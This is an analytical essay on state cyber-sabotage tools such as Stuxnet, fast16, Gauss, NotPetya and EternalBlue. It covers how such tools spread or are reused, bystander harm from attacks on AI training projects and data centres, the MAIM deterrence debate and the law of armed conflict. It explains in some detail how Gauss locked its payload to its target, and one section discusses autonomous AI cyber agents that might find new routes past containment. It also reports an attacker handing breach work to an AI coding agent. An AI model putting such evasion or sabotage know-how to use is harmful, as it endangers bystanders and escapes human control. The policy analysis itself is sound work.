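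Much of the remaining difference depends on whether a tool limited its own spread and whether it checked that it had reached its target before doing damage. Stuxnet checked its target well but limited its spread poorly, so it infected computers in more than 155 countries and damaged equipment in one. HermeticWiper stayed in a few networks because its spread was well limited, but it had no known target check and could destroy any computer it reached there. WannaCry had neither safeguard until a researcher activated its kill switch by registering a web address. Neither would have helped Viasat's customers, because the attackers disabled a service that bystanders shared with the Ukrainian military.

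Neither safeguard prevents copying. The NSA apparently chose EternalBlue's targets one at a time, yet the exploit ended up in two of the most damaging worms on record. An exploit attracts new users if they can get a copy and it works on common software that many people have not patched, but fast16 had no known exploit for others to reuse.

In September 2026 an unknown researcher published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code, publishes it on Github*. This makes the code easier to copy but probably adds little danger, since Microsoft patched the flaws it exploited long ago. Stuxnet's target check protected bystanders for years, but it didn't stop people from studying the worm.

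### Can engineers limit both harm and reuse?

Bellovin, Landau and Lin (2017) proposed ways to do both in *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons*. They consider a weapon discriminating only if the attacker can direct it at chosen targets and hitting those targets does little harm to anyone else.

To meet the first condition, they want malware to compare its surroundings with a detailed description of the target before it acts. Ideally the description would include the serial numbers of the target's equipment. The copying itself must also not cause disruption. Stuxnet would pass this test, but the Morris worm of 1988 would fail because it overloaded many of the roughly 6,000 computers it infected, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

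They also discuss marking hospitals and other protected sites, either on a public list of network addresses or with a special file that malware could look for. They see serious problems with this, because an army could put a hospital's marker on its own computers, and an intruder who searched for the marker might reveal his presence.

To guard against reuse, they recommend self-deleting exploits and payloads encrypted with a key taken from the target's machines. After the operation, the attacker can also disclose the flaw it exploited so that others can patch it.

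Stuxnet and fast16 support the advice on aiming. Both had detailed checks, and neither is known to have damaged anything outside its target. The second condition is harder to meet, as the Viasat attack showed. Bellovin and colleagues recognised that an attacker can watch for harm to connected systems only if he knows they are connected.

The paper's measures against reuse cover only some of the ways that tools have reached new users. An exploit that deletes itself from the victim's disk can still survive in recorded network traffic, which is probably how Buckeye got its copy. The paper also treats reuse mainly as a result of using a weapon, but self-deletion and encryption on the target's machines don't protect against theft from the weapon's owner. EternalBlue became public through such a theft, and Peter Williams sold exploits that he had taken from his employer.

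The paper's cases are weak evidence that its controls work. It finds that the attacks on Estonia, Georgia, Iran and Sony did no significant damage beyond their targets. But the attackers flooded Estonian and Georgian sites with traffic and worked largely by hand at Sony, so only the attack on Iran depended on careful engineering of a worm. Shamoon, which the paper also mentions, stayed inside Saudi Aramco because it spread through the company's shared drives. All these attacks came before WannaCry and NotPetya.

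CyberSecPolitics' *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016) criticized an earlier draft of that paper for grouping spying tools with attack tools, and for drawing conclusions about preventing the spread of weapons that the reviewer thought history did not support. There is now a good reason for the grouping, because EternalBlue, an exploit built for spying, later became part of a wiper. The complaint about evidence is fairer, since Gauss is one of the few known cases in which encryption clearly kept outsiders from learning what a state's tool was for.

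### Gauss: a payload that nobody has publicly unlocked

Gauss collected browser passwords, bank logins and details of each computer's setup. Kaspersky (2012) recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May of that year, most of them in the Middle East. One module also carried a payload that the company's researchers could not decrypt.

Researchers who analyzed Stuxnet or fast16 could find a description of the target in the code, such as an arrangement of equipment or a density. Gauss's makers used encryption to avoid leaving such a description. Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012) explains the encryption as an attempt to avoid repeating an earlier episode, presumably the public analysis of Stuxnet.

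Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, a post by Kaspersky's researchers, describes how Gauss kept its payload locked. Gauss collected the names of certain folders on each computer and combined them in pairs. It put each pair through 10,000 rounds of a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number of fixed length and is impractical to reverse. It then compared the result with a number stored in its code, and used the same pair of names to calculate the payload's key only if the two numbers matched.

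The researchers could tell that one folder had an unusual name, perhaps beginning with a tilde or written in Arabic or Hebrew. They tried millions of combinations without success.

A rough calculation shows why the lock is easy to open on the right computer and hard to open elsewhere. A computer with 1,000 possible pairs of names needs 10 million hash calculations, at 10,000 per pair, which take seconds. An outsider who had narrowed each name to 10 million candidates would face 10^14 pairs and 10^18 calculations, which would take about 32 years at a billion calculations a second. More computers would shorten the search, but it would still fail if the right name was not among the candidates. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) gives the key's length as 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, far too many to guess the key directly.

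The contents of Gauss's encrypted payload were still unknown at the end of 2012, according to Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012). Jens Steube, who wrote the password-cracking program hashcat, had just released a free tool for attacking the encryption. In *What ever happened with Gauss?*, a post on hashcat's forum, abc882 (2020) wondered whether somebody had cracked the payload and kept quiet. Nobody appears to have published a solution since, though an intelligence agency may well have one.

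Gauss is therefore good evidence that makers can hide a payload from strangers for years. The encryption also protected bystanders, because the payload could not run on their machines. But it covered only the payload, so researchers could still read how Gauss's files loaded through the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet had made famous. An exploit usually has to run before malware can inspect a computer, so makers cannot encrypt the exploit with a key that depends on what the malware finds there. This kind of encryption would not have kept EternalBlue from WannaCry's makers.

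The target could also unlock the payload, because the key came from its own computers. If the target was a state, it had the strongest motive to copy the tool, and the lock did little to stop it.

To use such a lock, the attacker must know the exact folder names, and the payload stays locked if somebody renames one. The lock also prevents everyone else from judging the danger. Kaspersky's researchers noted that the encrypted section was large enough to hold code like Stuxnet's, but they could not tell whether it was sabotage malware.

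Attackers still tie malware to particular machines. Antipov (2026), in *Ключ к вредоносу — серийный номер диска*, reports on a spying campaign in Central Asia whose malware used a disk's serial number as its key.

### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Precise targeting takes time. Maschmeyer's 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma* argues that attackers can rarely have speed, intensity and control together. Speed is the time from the start of preparation to the effect. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the systems the attackers have entered and what happens as a result.

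These goals conflict because attackers depend on systems that somebody else designed and can repair. If they hurry, they have less time to study those systems, so they make more mistakes. If they enter more systems, somebody is more likely to notice. Avoiding mistakes and outside damage takes more preparation and usually means accepting a smaller effect.

Maschmeyer tests the idea on five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to Russia. In 2014 hackers prepared for only two or three months before disrupting the election commission's computers, and staff restored them from backups before the vote. A 2015 attack on the power grid took 19 months to prepare and cut power to 230,000 people, but for only six hours. The next attack on the grid took 31 months. Its malware could have damaged equipment, but the hackers got the network addresses wrong, and engineers restored power within 75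 minutes.

The comparison between NotPetya and BadRabbit matters most for understanding harm to bystanders. NotPetya took about six months to prepare and reached organisations in 65 countries. An expert Maschmeyer interviewed estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone, while the Council on Foreign Relations puts the worldwide total at about 200,000. Maschmeyer cites ESET's finding that the attackers had underestimated how far it would spread, and treats the damage abroad as a loss of control. The attackers seem more likely to have been indifferent to that damage, which would mean they gave up control rather than lost it, but either explanation fits his theory.

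BadRabbit took 12 months of work and hit only about 200 targets, because victims had to click on a fake software update. Maschmeyer sees the longer work and smaller reach as a trade-off for more control. But by his dating, work on BadRabbit began in September 2016, three months before work on NotPetya, and the two shared most of their code. The extra months therefore can't all have been spent making a safer successor to NotPetya. About 65 per cent of BadRabbit's victims were also in Russia, which is strange for a well-controlled Russian operation.

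Stuxnet fits the theory better, since its makers spent about five years on a precise payload. WannaCry fits as the opposite case, since its makers attacked within a month of EternalBlue's publication and had little control over where the worm went. The Viasat attack is harder to classify. It worked quickly once it began, but nobody has published how long the attackers prepared, and they may have achieved exactly the effect they wanted even though they also cut off tens of thousands of outsiders.

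Maschmeyer's measure of control combines early discovery, technical failure, quick repair and damage to outsiders. Stuxnet infected computers beyond its target but did them little damage. The risk to bystanders also depends on the kind of payload the attackers want. Stuxnet's makers had to learn the details of the plant to damage its centrifuges, so adding a check for the target took little extra work. A wiper works on almost any computer, so its makers gain nothing from such a check unless they care about bystanders or fear the consequences, and they can easily leave it out when they are in a hurry.

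Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of what cyber operations can achieve ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations become less attractive as goals become more urgent and important. A government trying to stop a rival's AI project at short notice would have such a goal.

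### Is fast16 an exception?

fast16 seems to have combined a serious effect with tight control and years of secrecy. Maschmeyer expects operations with high intensity and control to be so slow that somebody will probably discover them too early.

However, its makers do not seem to have worked fast. Symantec considered their knowledge of detonation models very unusual for 2005, and they apparently kept adding rules as the target changed its software. They also aimed at very few users, even if the effect on each was severe. Nobody knows how much the false results delayed the weapons work.

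An operation that scored high on speed, intensity and control would count against Maschmeyer's theory, but the evidence does not show that fast16 did. Its long secrecy is more surprising, though nobody knows how rare that is, because similar tools may remain undiscovered.

### The cases that nobody knows about

The known cases probably overstate how often sabotage malware escapes, because malware that stays contained is less likely to be discovered. A worm on 100,000 computers will almost certainly reach somebody who studies malware, but one confined to a single laboratory may never do so. The first public analysis of fast16 came more than 20 years after its creation.

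Suppose states have released 100 sabotage tools and ten of them spread beyond their targets. If researchers discover nine of those ten but only nine of the 90 contained tools, half of the 18 known tools will have spread, although the true rate is one in ten. These numbers are invented, and no one has the data to replace them.

The bias is smaller for attacks with obvious effects, because people notice wiped computers and dead modems however well the attackers contained the damage. So the finding that most Russian wipers in Ukraine stayed in the networks where attackers put them is more reliable than any escape rate based on quiet tools such as Stuxnet and fast16. The five operations Maschmeyer studied were all disruptive and became public, so they cannot show how often a slow, careful operation succeeds unnoticed.

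Secrecy also hides failures. If a tool like fast16 falsified an innocent engineer's results, the engineer would probably blame the software. If operators noticed that their malware had spread to the wrong network, they would have good reason to remove it quietly. Lin (2017) cites Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, who said that even the phrase "offensive cyber operations" was classified in the early 2000s. Lin argues that such secrecy keeps people from learning across organisational boundaries. One agency's planners may therefore not know about another's accident.

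Copying is probably more common than the known cases suggest, because researchers may recognise a copy only if the original leaks, as happened with Jian.

The public record is a poor basis for estimating how often tools escape, because an unknown number of contained tools remain hidden. It is better evidence of how they escape, since those hidden tools don't change why Stuxnet spread.

### Would autonomous AI agents be harder to contain?

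Stuxnet and the other worms followed rules that programmers had written in advance. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) warn about AI agents that would plan and carry out attacks by themselves. They argue that a drone that escapes human control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software needs neither and can copy itself.

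Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a state leverage over its rivals. A small state might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys its government. They fear these incentives would lead states to deploy agents before testing them fully.

When they wrote in June 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought AI tools could already handle most stages of an attack but could not yet reliably decide what to do inside an unfamiliar network. Attackers have since used AI agents in real operations. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in a regularly updated catalogue of attack techniques, lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker gave work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding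 agent. A person assigned that work, so the case is weak evidence of how an unsupervised agent would behave.

An autonomous agent could get around limits that work on a simple worm. fast16's known spreading code could spread only to local addresses. An agent ordered to reach a particular target might find another route, such as a technician's laptop, unless something outside the agent blocked it. A patch can stop a worm that relies on one exploit, but an agent might look for another flaw. Tests before release would also be less informative, because an agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation.

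The need for computing power could limit the danger from AI agents used as malware. The most capable AI models need far more of it than an office PC has, so an agent built on such a model could not install itself on hospital computers as WannaCry did. It would probably direct the attack from servers elsewhere, and whoever controlled those servers could shut it down. Victims would also have less code to capture, although they could still record the exploits it sent. This protection would weaken if small models became good enough or if an agent could take over suitable servers. It would not help with a target behind an air gap, because the agent would have to bring its model along.

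The ability to adapt could also make an agent more selective than a worm. Bellovin and colleagues suggested that malware working without an operator might need to gather its own intelligence, and compared such malware to a smart bomb with a camera that could detect children. Stuxnet could check only for what its makers had anticipated. An agent might read the files on a server, discover that a pharmacy chain depends on the server, and stop or ask its operators what to do. An agent that could study a network in hours instead of months might also ease Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed and control.

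That is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it yet. An agent cannot read about a dependency that nobody has recorded, and a longer search gives defenders more chances to notice the agent. Defenders could also plant files that make a military server look like a hospital's. Above all, the attackers would have to want the agent to spare bystanders. NotPetya's makers could have identified foreign companies, but there is no sign that they tried to spare any.

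## What a cyberattack on an AI project could damage beyond it

As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have sabotaged an AI training project with a cyberattack. Such an attack may have happened in secret, as the fast16 attack did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) listed historical precedents for sabotage between states as a research question, and noted that the known cases had typically occurred in wartime.

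Estimates of the harm to bystanders therefore have to be based on other events. Insiders have tampered with AI training, drones have destroyed parts of commercial data centres, and a faulty security update once disabled millions of computers.

### Corrupting a training run

A training run is the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. Hendrycks and colleagues describe hackers who quietly degrade this process so that the finished model performs poorly. If the attack does only that, the developer bears most of the harm. For example, repeating a run that uses 50,000 chips for 30 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost $72 million and take another month, but it would not interrupt services at hospitals or banks.

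The closest real cases were the work of insiders at Chinese companies. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for tampering with colleagues' model training, then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). The company said he had disrupted a research project but no official projects or other business operations, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan. In October 2026 he said he had stopped another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026).

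Former colleagues describe much more damage. In their account, which the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) partly checked, the tampering disrupted two projects for four months, including a video model important to ByteDance's strategy. But even they describe no victims outside the company. ByteDance has appealed, and the case is still open.

In a separate case, Beijing's first criminal prosecution for damaging an AI model, an engineer received five years and ten months in prison and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan, according to a report carried by Sina (2026).

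These cases support the view that a corrupted run mainly hurts its developer. However, both men already had access, so they did not need malware that could spread to reach its target. Outsiders could also suffer if a developer released a corrupted model without noticing the problem. Customers might lose little from a model that was slightly worse at everything, because they could compare it with a competitor's. A model that failed only on certain subjects would be harder to detect, and a bank or clinic might rely on its answers for months. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, it could not recall the copies.

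The harm would also be wider if the attackers corrupted a resource many developers use, such as a public training dataset, instead of one developer's copy.

### What AI projects share with everyone else

Many AI developers rent their computers from cloud companies, which also serve shops, banks and ministries. A cloud company groups its data centres into regions and runs each region largely as a unit. The company's identity system controls who can log in, and its management systems start, stop and update thousands of machines. An attacker who disabled either system to stop an AI project could lock out other customers in the same region. The attacks on Viasat and Stryker used management systems of this type.

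AI projects also share software with the rest of the economy. Most large AI clusters run Linux, the free operating system that most web servers use, and many developers train their models with PyTorch, a free set of tools that began at Meta. In December 2022 someone put a data-stealing program into a component of PyTorch's test version. It could reach anyone who installed that version over about five days, from students to staff at leading laboratories. The attacker evidently was not targeting a particular project, but a state that used the same route against one laboratory would have infected the students too.

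Even a well-isolated data centre shares a power grid with its neighbours. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same moment. The grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts more than its customers were using, and operators had to cut generation to keep the voltage from rising too far. Nobody lost power. An attack that abruptly shut down several very large AI sites could disturb the grid in the same way, even if the malware never infected a power company's systems.

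An attack on the power or water supply itself would be worse for bystanders, since households use the same supply. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that rivals will target the data centres that train and run military AI, and will also use propaganda to stir up local opposition to the electrical and water projects that serve them.

How much an attack spills over therefore depends partly on where the training happens. At a site built only for training, with its own network and staff accounts, an attack on the computers would stop the developer's work and not much else. A cluster inside a commercial cloud is riskier to attack, because the attacker may not know which systems the cluster shares with other customers.

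Isolation can put bystanders at risk, though, because attackers facing an air gap may resort to malware that spreads through the site's suppliers, as Stuxnet's makers did. Such an attack would be less likely to interrupt anyone else's service but more likely to infect computers elsewhere. A cluster used only for training may also be running the finished model for millions of customers within months.

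### What failed when drones hit Yandex

Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, runs a search engine, a taxi service, a payment system and a cloud business. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centres within a week. The three had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, and Yandex's cloud had about 64,000 customers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*.

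People had trouble with email, taxis, food deliveries and payments. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes a user who could not buy food because all their money was in a Yandex account. The outages also affected news sites, St Petersburg airport's website and services people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

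The strikes harmed the customers more than the AI computers. Yandex trained its models on three supercomputers in the damaged data centres. On 26 October it said that all three were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer locations and that they would resume training once back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex had reason to play down its losses, but even on its own account the supercomputers were still offline more than two weeks after the first strike. The strikes delayed Russian AI work, but they also seriously harmed people who had nothing to do with it.

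That disruption had little to do with the size of the buildings. American companies are building AI sites that will use more than a gigawatt each, about nine times the capacity of the three Yandex centres together. If such a site only trained models, its loss would probably disrupt far fewer people's lives than the Yandex attacks did. But sites often train models and also run services people use. Two of the three Yandex centres did both, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

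In November Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 per cent of the data in its cloud. The rest, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, was permanently lost because the drones had wrecked the equipment and the owners had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)). Meanwhile, the company had changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes. As with NotPetya, bystanders may have to bear much of the loss.

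Customers who wanted to leave had limited choices. Yandex arranged for three competitors to take them, including VK Cloud, which belongs to the company behind the social network VKontakte. Ukrainian drones also hit a VKontakte server farm, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

The strikes are good evidence of who depends on a national cloud company, but less useful for predicting how long a cyberattack's effects would last. Experts expected Yandex to need about six months to replace its damaged equipment. Malware usually leaves buildings and chips intact, so a company with good backups could recover sooner. But the drones left three of Yandex's six data centres standing, and an attacker who controlled the company's management systems might have disabled all six. Such an attacker might also have wiped the backups that saved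 many customers, as Predatory Sparrow did at Bank Sepah.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies lost services.

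The known victims were ordinary companies. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists disruption at the ride-hailing service Careem, the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay, and two large banks.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). It is unclear whether any of that work ran in the damaged buildings. If a state treats a cloud company as a military target because of one customer, its attacks can harm thousands of other customers without affecting that one.

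AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres meant to keep customers running if one group fails. Morocco World News reported that the strikes significantly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Customers who had spread their work across zones within the region were prepared for a fire or power cut in one place, but not for an attack on several.

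In September AWS announced that it could not restore the data stored only in one of its Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, but most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Distance protected the other regions from drones, but it would help less against malware that used a management or identity system shared by several regions.

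A drone hits whatever is in the building, so the strikes in the Gulf and on Yandex can't show whether an attacker could single out an AI project inside a cloud. A cyberattacker who knew which machines the project used could in principle spare other users of the cloud, but the attack would still affect anyone who depended on the project's own machines.

### One bad update, 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed the entire computer, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

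CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the affected machines could not reliably download a fix, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Viasat's customers had earlier had a similar problem with their modems.

CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled about 40 times as many computers as the Council on Foreign Relations counted for NotPetya, but it probably caused losses of a similar order. Parametrix, which analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the update cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The comparison is rough because the two totals cover different victims. The cost per computer was much lower, probably in part because the update destroyed no data and CrowdStrike explained the fault and supplied a fix within hours. An attacker who sent a wiper through the same channel would not explain what went wrong or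 supply a fix.

The outage is therefore useful evidence of how fast a trusted program can disable machines around the world, and deliberate sabotage through such a program could probably do more damage. It is weaker evidence about an attack on AI training, because the update affected only Windows. Most AI clusters would have kept running even as the engineers' office laptops failed.

A state that secretly controlled a supplier's updates could also be more selective about which customers it attacked. In 2020 Russian spies hid a backdoor in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. About 18,000 customers received it, but the American government found that the spies went on to break into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. They were stealing information and wanted to stay hidden, which gave them a reason to hold back. A saboteur aiming at one AI laboratory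 would have a similar reason until the moment of the attack, but every other customer that had received the backdoor would still have to clean its systems afterwards.

### Who would be exposed to a copied tool

A state that builds a tool to sabotage a rival's AI project takes the same risk the NSA took with EternalBlue if its own AI companies use the hardware or software that the tool attacks.

On that measure the United States has the most to lose. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the group's database of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The database covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and the shares may have changed since. If these shares are roughly right, a Chinese agency that captured an American tool could use it against about five times as much computing power in the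 United States as the Americans could attack in China.

To be reused against the state that built it, the tool would have to work on both countries' systems. Linux and PyTorch are common in both the US and China, and many Chinese developers have trained their models on chips from the American company Nvidia. The Russian company Yandex also uses Nvidia's A100 chips in its supercomputers. However, American export controls and China's own policy have pushed Chinese developers towards domestic chips, especially Huawei's, which come with their own software. An exploit for Huawei's software would be of little use against an American cluster that doesn't run it. As the two countries' systems diverge, a state therefore risks less by losing control of a tool built for its rival's systems.

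A state could also protect its own systems by fixing a flaw at home before exploiting it abroad. This would be feasible for a flaw in equipment that only a few laboratories use, but fixing a flaw in Linux would mean telling thousands of organisations, which would alert rivals.

The payload may also be easier to reuse than Stuxnet's or fast16's. AI developers solve similar problems with many of the same tools, so a payload that spoiled one company's training might need only modest changes to spoil another's. No such payload is public, so this is a guess. However, the leading laboratories write much of their own training software, and a payload tailored to one laboratory's code would probably fail elsewhere.

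States with little AI computing power have less reason to worry that others will copy their malware and use it against them. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, so Russia would have few advanced AI projects to lose. But the malware might also work on ordinary cloud services, and the Yandex outages suggest how much Russians rely on those.

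Rivals can also copy the choice of target, even without captured code. In September 2026 Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres, and one strike cut off the fixed internet connections of about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Moscow claimed that Ukraine's armed forces were using the data centres. Ukraine had been attacking Russian infrastructure for months, but according to *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026), data centres became part of that campaign only with the October strikes on Yandex. "We always respond in kind," President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters. The two countries were already at war, so rivals at peace might be slower to retaliate. They would also have more to lose, since most of their data centres are still intact.

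## How far these risks should limit sabotage of AI projects

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues made the main published case for threatening to sabotage AI projects. They worry about superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A state that alone had it might dominate all others, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Either risk would give rivals reason to stop such a project, and a government that expected them to try would have less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and defend.

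Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. The lowest step is spying, followed by covert sabotage such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. The higher steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They want states to develop more cyberattacks to avoid using missiles. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a victim might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some of these attacks to cause "minimal diplomatic fallout".

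Several proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* would limit harm to bystanders. States would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Rivals would make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, and AI systems might one day carry out those inspections without revealing company secrets.

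Distance would help less against malware. The equivalent protection would be to train advanced models on computers not shared with other customers. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* mentions more specialised AI infrastructure as one step that could support a MAIM regime, but does not develop the idea.

### Would sabotage achieve enough, and would it stay limited?

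Harm to bystanders is harder to justify if the attack achieves little. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could rebuild a damaged data centre or move the training elsewhere. MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the most advanced AI development, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and, if they notice a problem, can go back to a copy saved before the sabotage. It also notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In role-playing exercises, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both without stopping either. These exercises are weak evidence, because the people running them have to guess how well sabotage works.

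MIRI argues that a government hoping to dominate the world will probably tolerate sabotage that only causes delay. Its rivals would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This could harm bystanders, because a rival might start with a tool as carefully targeted as fast16 and then attack a power grid if that failed.

Governments might also attack the wrong project. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead in AI, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Sabotage would then harm the cloud's users without stopping anything dangerous. Arnold also fears that each side would try to strike first because it expected the other to. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats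 an earlier warning he made with two RAND colleagues about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The victim's response could be extreme. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear strategy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think this possibility could deter China from sabotaging an American AI project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states have every reason to spy on each other's AI projects and prepare cyberattacks anyway, so clear escalation ladders and inspections would make a dangerous situation safer. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line, since no rival has shut down the US power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody knows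 exactly how much damage would bring a US nuclear response.

They give one example of a red line, a huge group of AI systems developing its own successors without human help. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They think sabotage can be useful even if the project continues, because it shows how seriously a rival takes the danger and makes the developer spend money on protection.

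Hendrycks and Khoja are right that mistaken intelligence could start a conflict under almost any policy. But the harm that sabotage tools do to bystanders depends on which tools states choose to build and use, so it is not a general feature of the AI race.

### What the debate leaves out

Hardly anyone in this debate discusses sabotage tools that escape or are reused by others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, but their chapter on deterrence does not mention the computers Stuxnet infected elsewhere or the criminals who used its shortcut exploit. In another chapter they warn that operators of power and water systems can take years to install patches. They do not add that this delay would also leave those systems vulnerable to an exploit leaked from a state's stock of AI sabotage tools.

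The danger begins with espionage, the lowest step of the ladder. To spy on most AI companies, they write, a state needs only a zero-day exploit for the iPhone or for Slack, the workplace messaging program. Coruna's iPhone exploits ended up with criminals who stole from ordinary iPhone owners.

An escaped tool could also disrupt the escalation ladder, which works only if governments choose each step deliberately. If malware meant to spoil a training run spread to a power company and cut off a city's electricity, the victim would see a much more severe attack than the attacker had chosen, and might not believe it was an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if nobody can identify the saboteur, but the victim may then retaliate against the wrong country.

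Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. One is for AI companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what they are doing and sabotage them without missiles. Companies would then be protected against criminals but not against the most capable states. This policy works only while criminals lack the states' tools, and criminals have already obtained one of them, EternalBlue.

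### What the law allows

The law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks on civilians or civilian property. The International Committee of the Red Cross applies these rules to cyberattacks too. According to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 guide by legal experts, a cyber weapon breaks the ban on indiscriminate weapons if its users cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The manual counts only harmful effects, so code that spreads widely but does no more than annoy civilians does not break the ban.

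By this standard, a wartime attack with Stuxnet would probably not have been indiscriminate, because its payload ran only on one plant's equipment. NotPetya is close to what the rule forbids, since it destroyed data on almost any computer where it could run. But the ICRC considers it unsettled whether civilian data has the same protection as civilian objects, and whether disrupting a system without physical damage counts as an attack. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data was not an object. If they are right, some of the rules might not cover malware that only erased a cloud company's records.

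A well-aimed attack is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Scenario 28*, a hypothetical case from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), describes a tool much like one that a state might build against an AI project. Military hackers use a zero-day to attack an enemy's command system with malware that copies itself. They add a target check but still expect a moderate chance that the malware will spread and damage civilian computers, including some in other countries. The attackers would have to decide how much weight to give to those foreign civilians, as would a state attacking a cloud company with customers on several continents.

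It is also unclear when an AI company is a lawful target. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises this question about companies and scientists whose AI supports warfighting or important military logistics. A data centre that guides drones in a current war probably qualifies. It is harder to justify an attack on a laboratory whose next model might help design weapons, because the law requires the attack to offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

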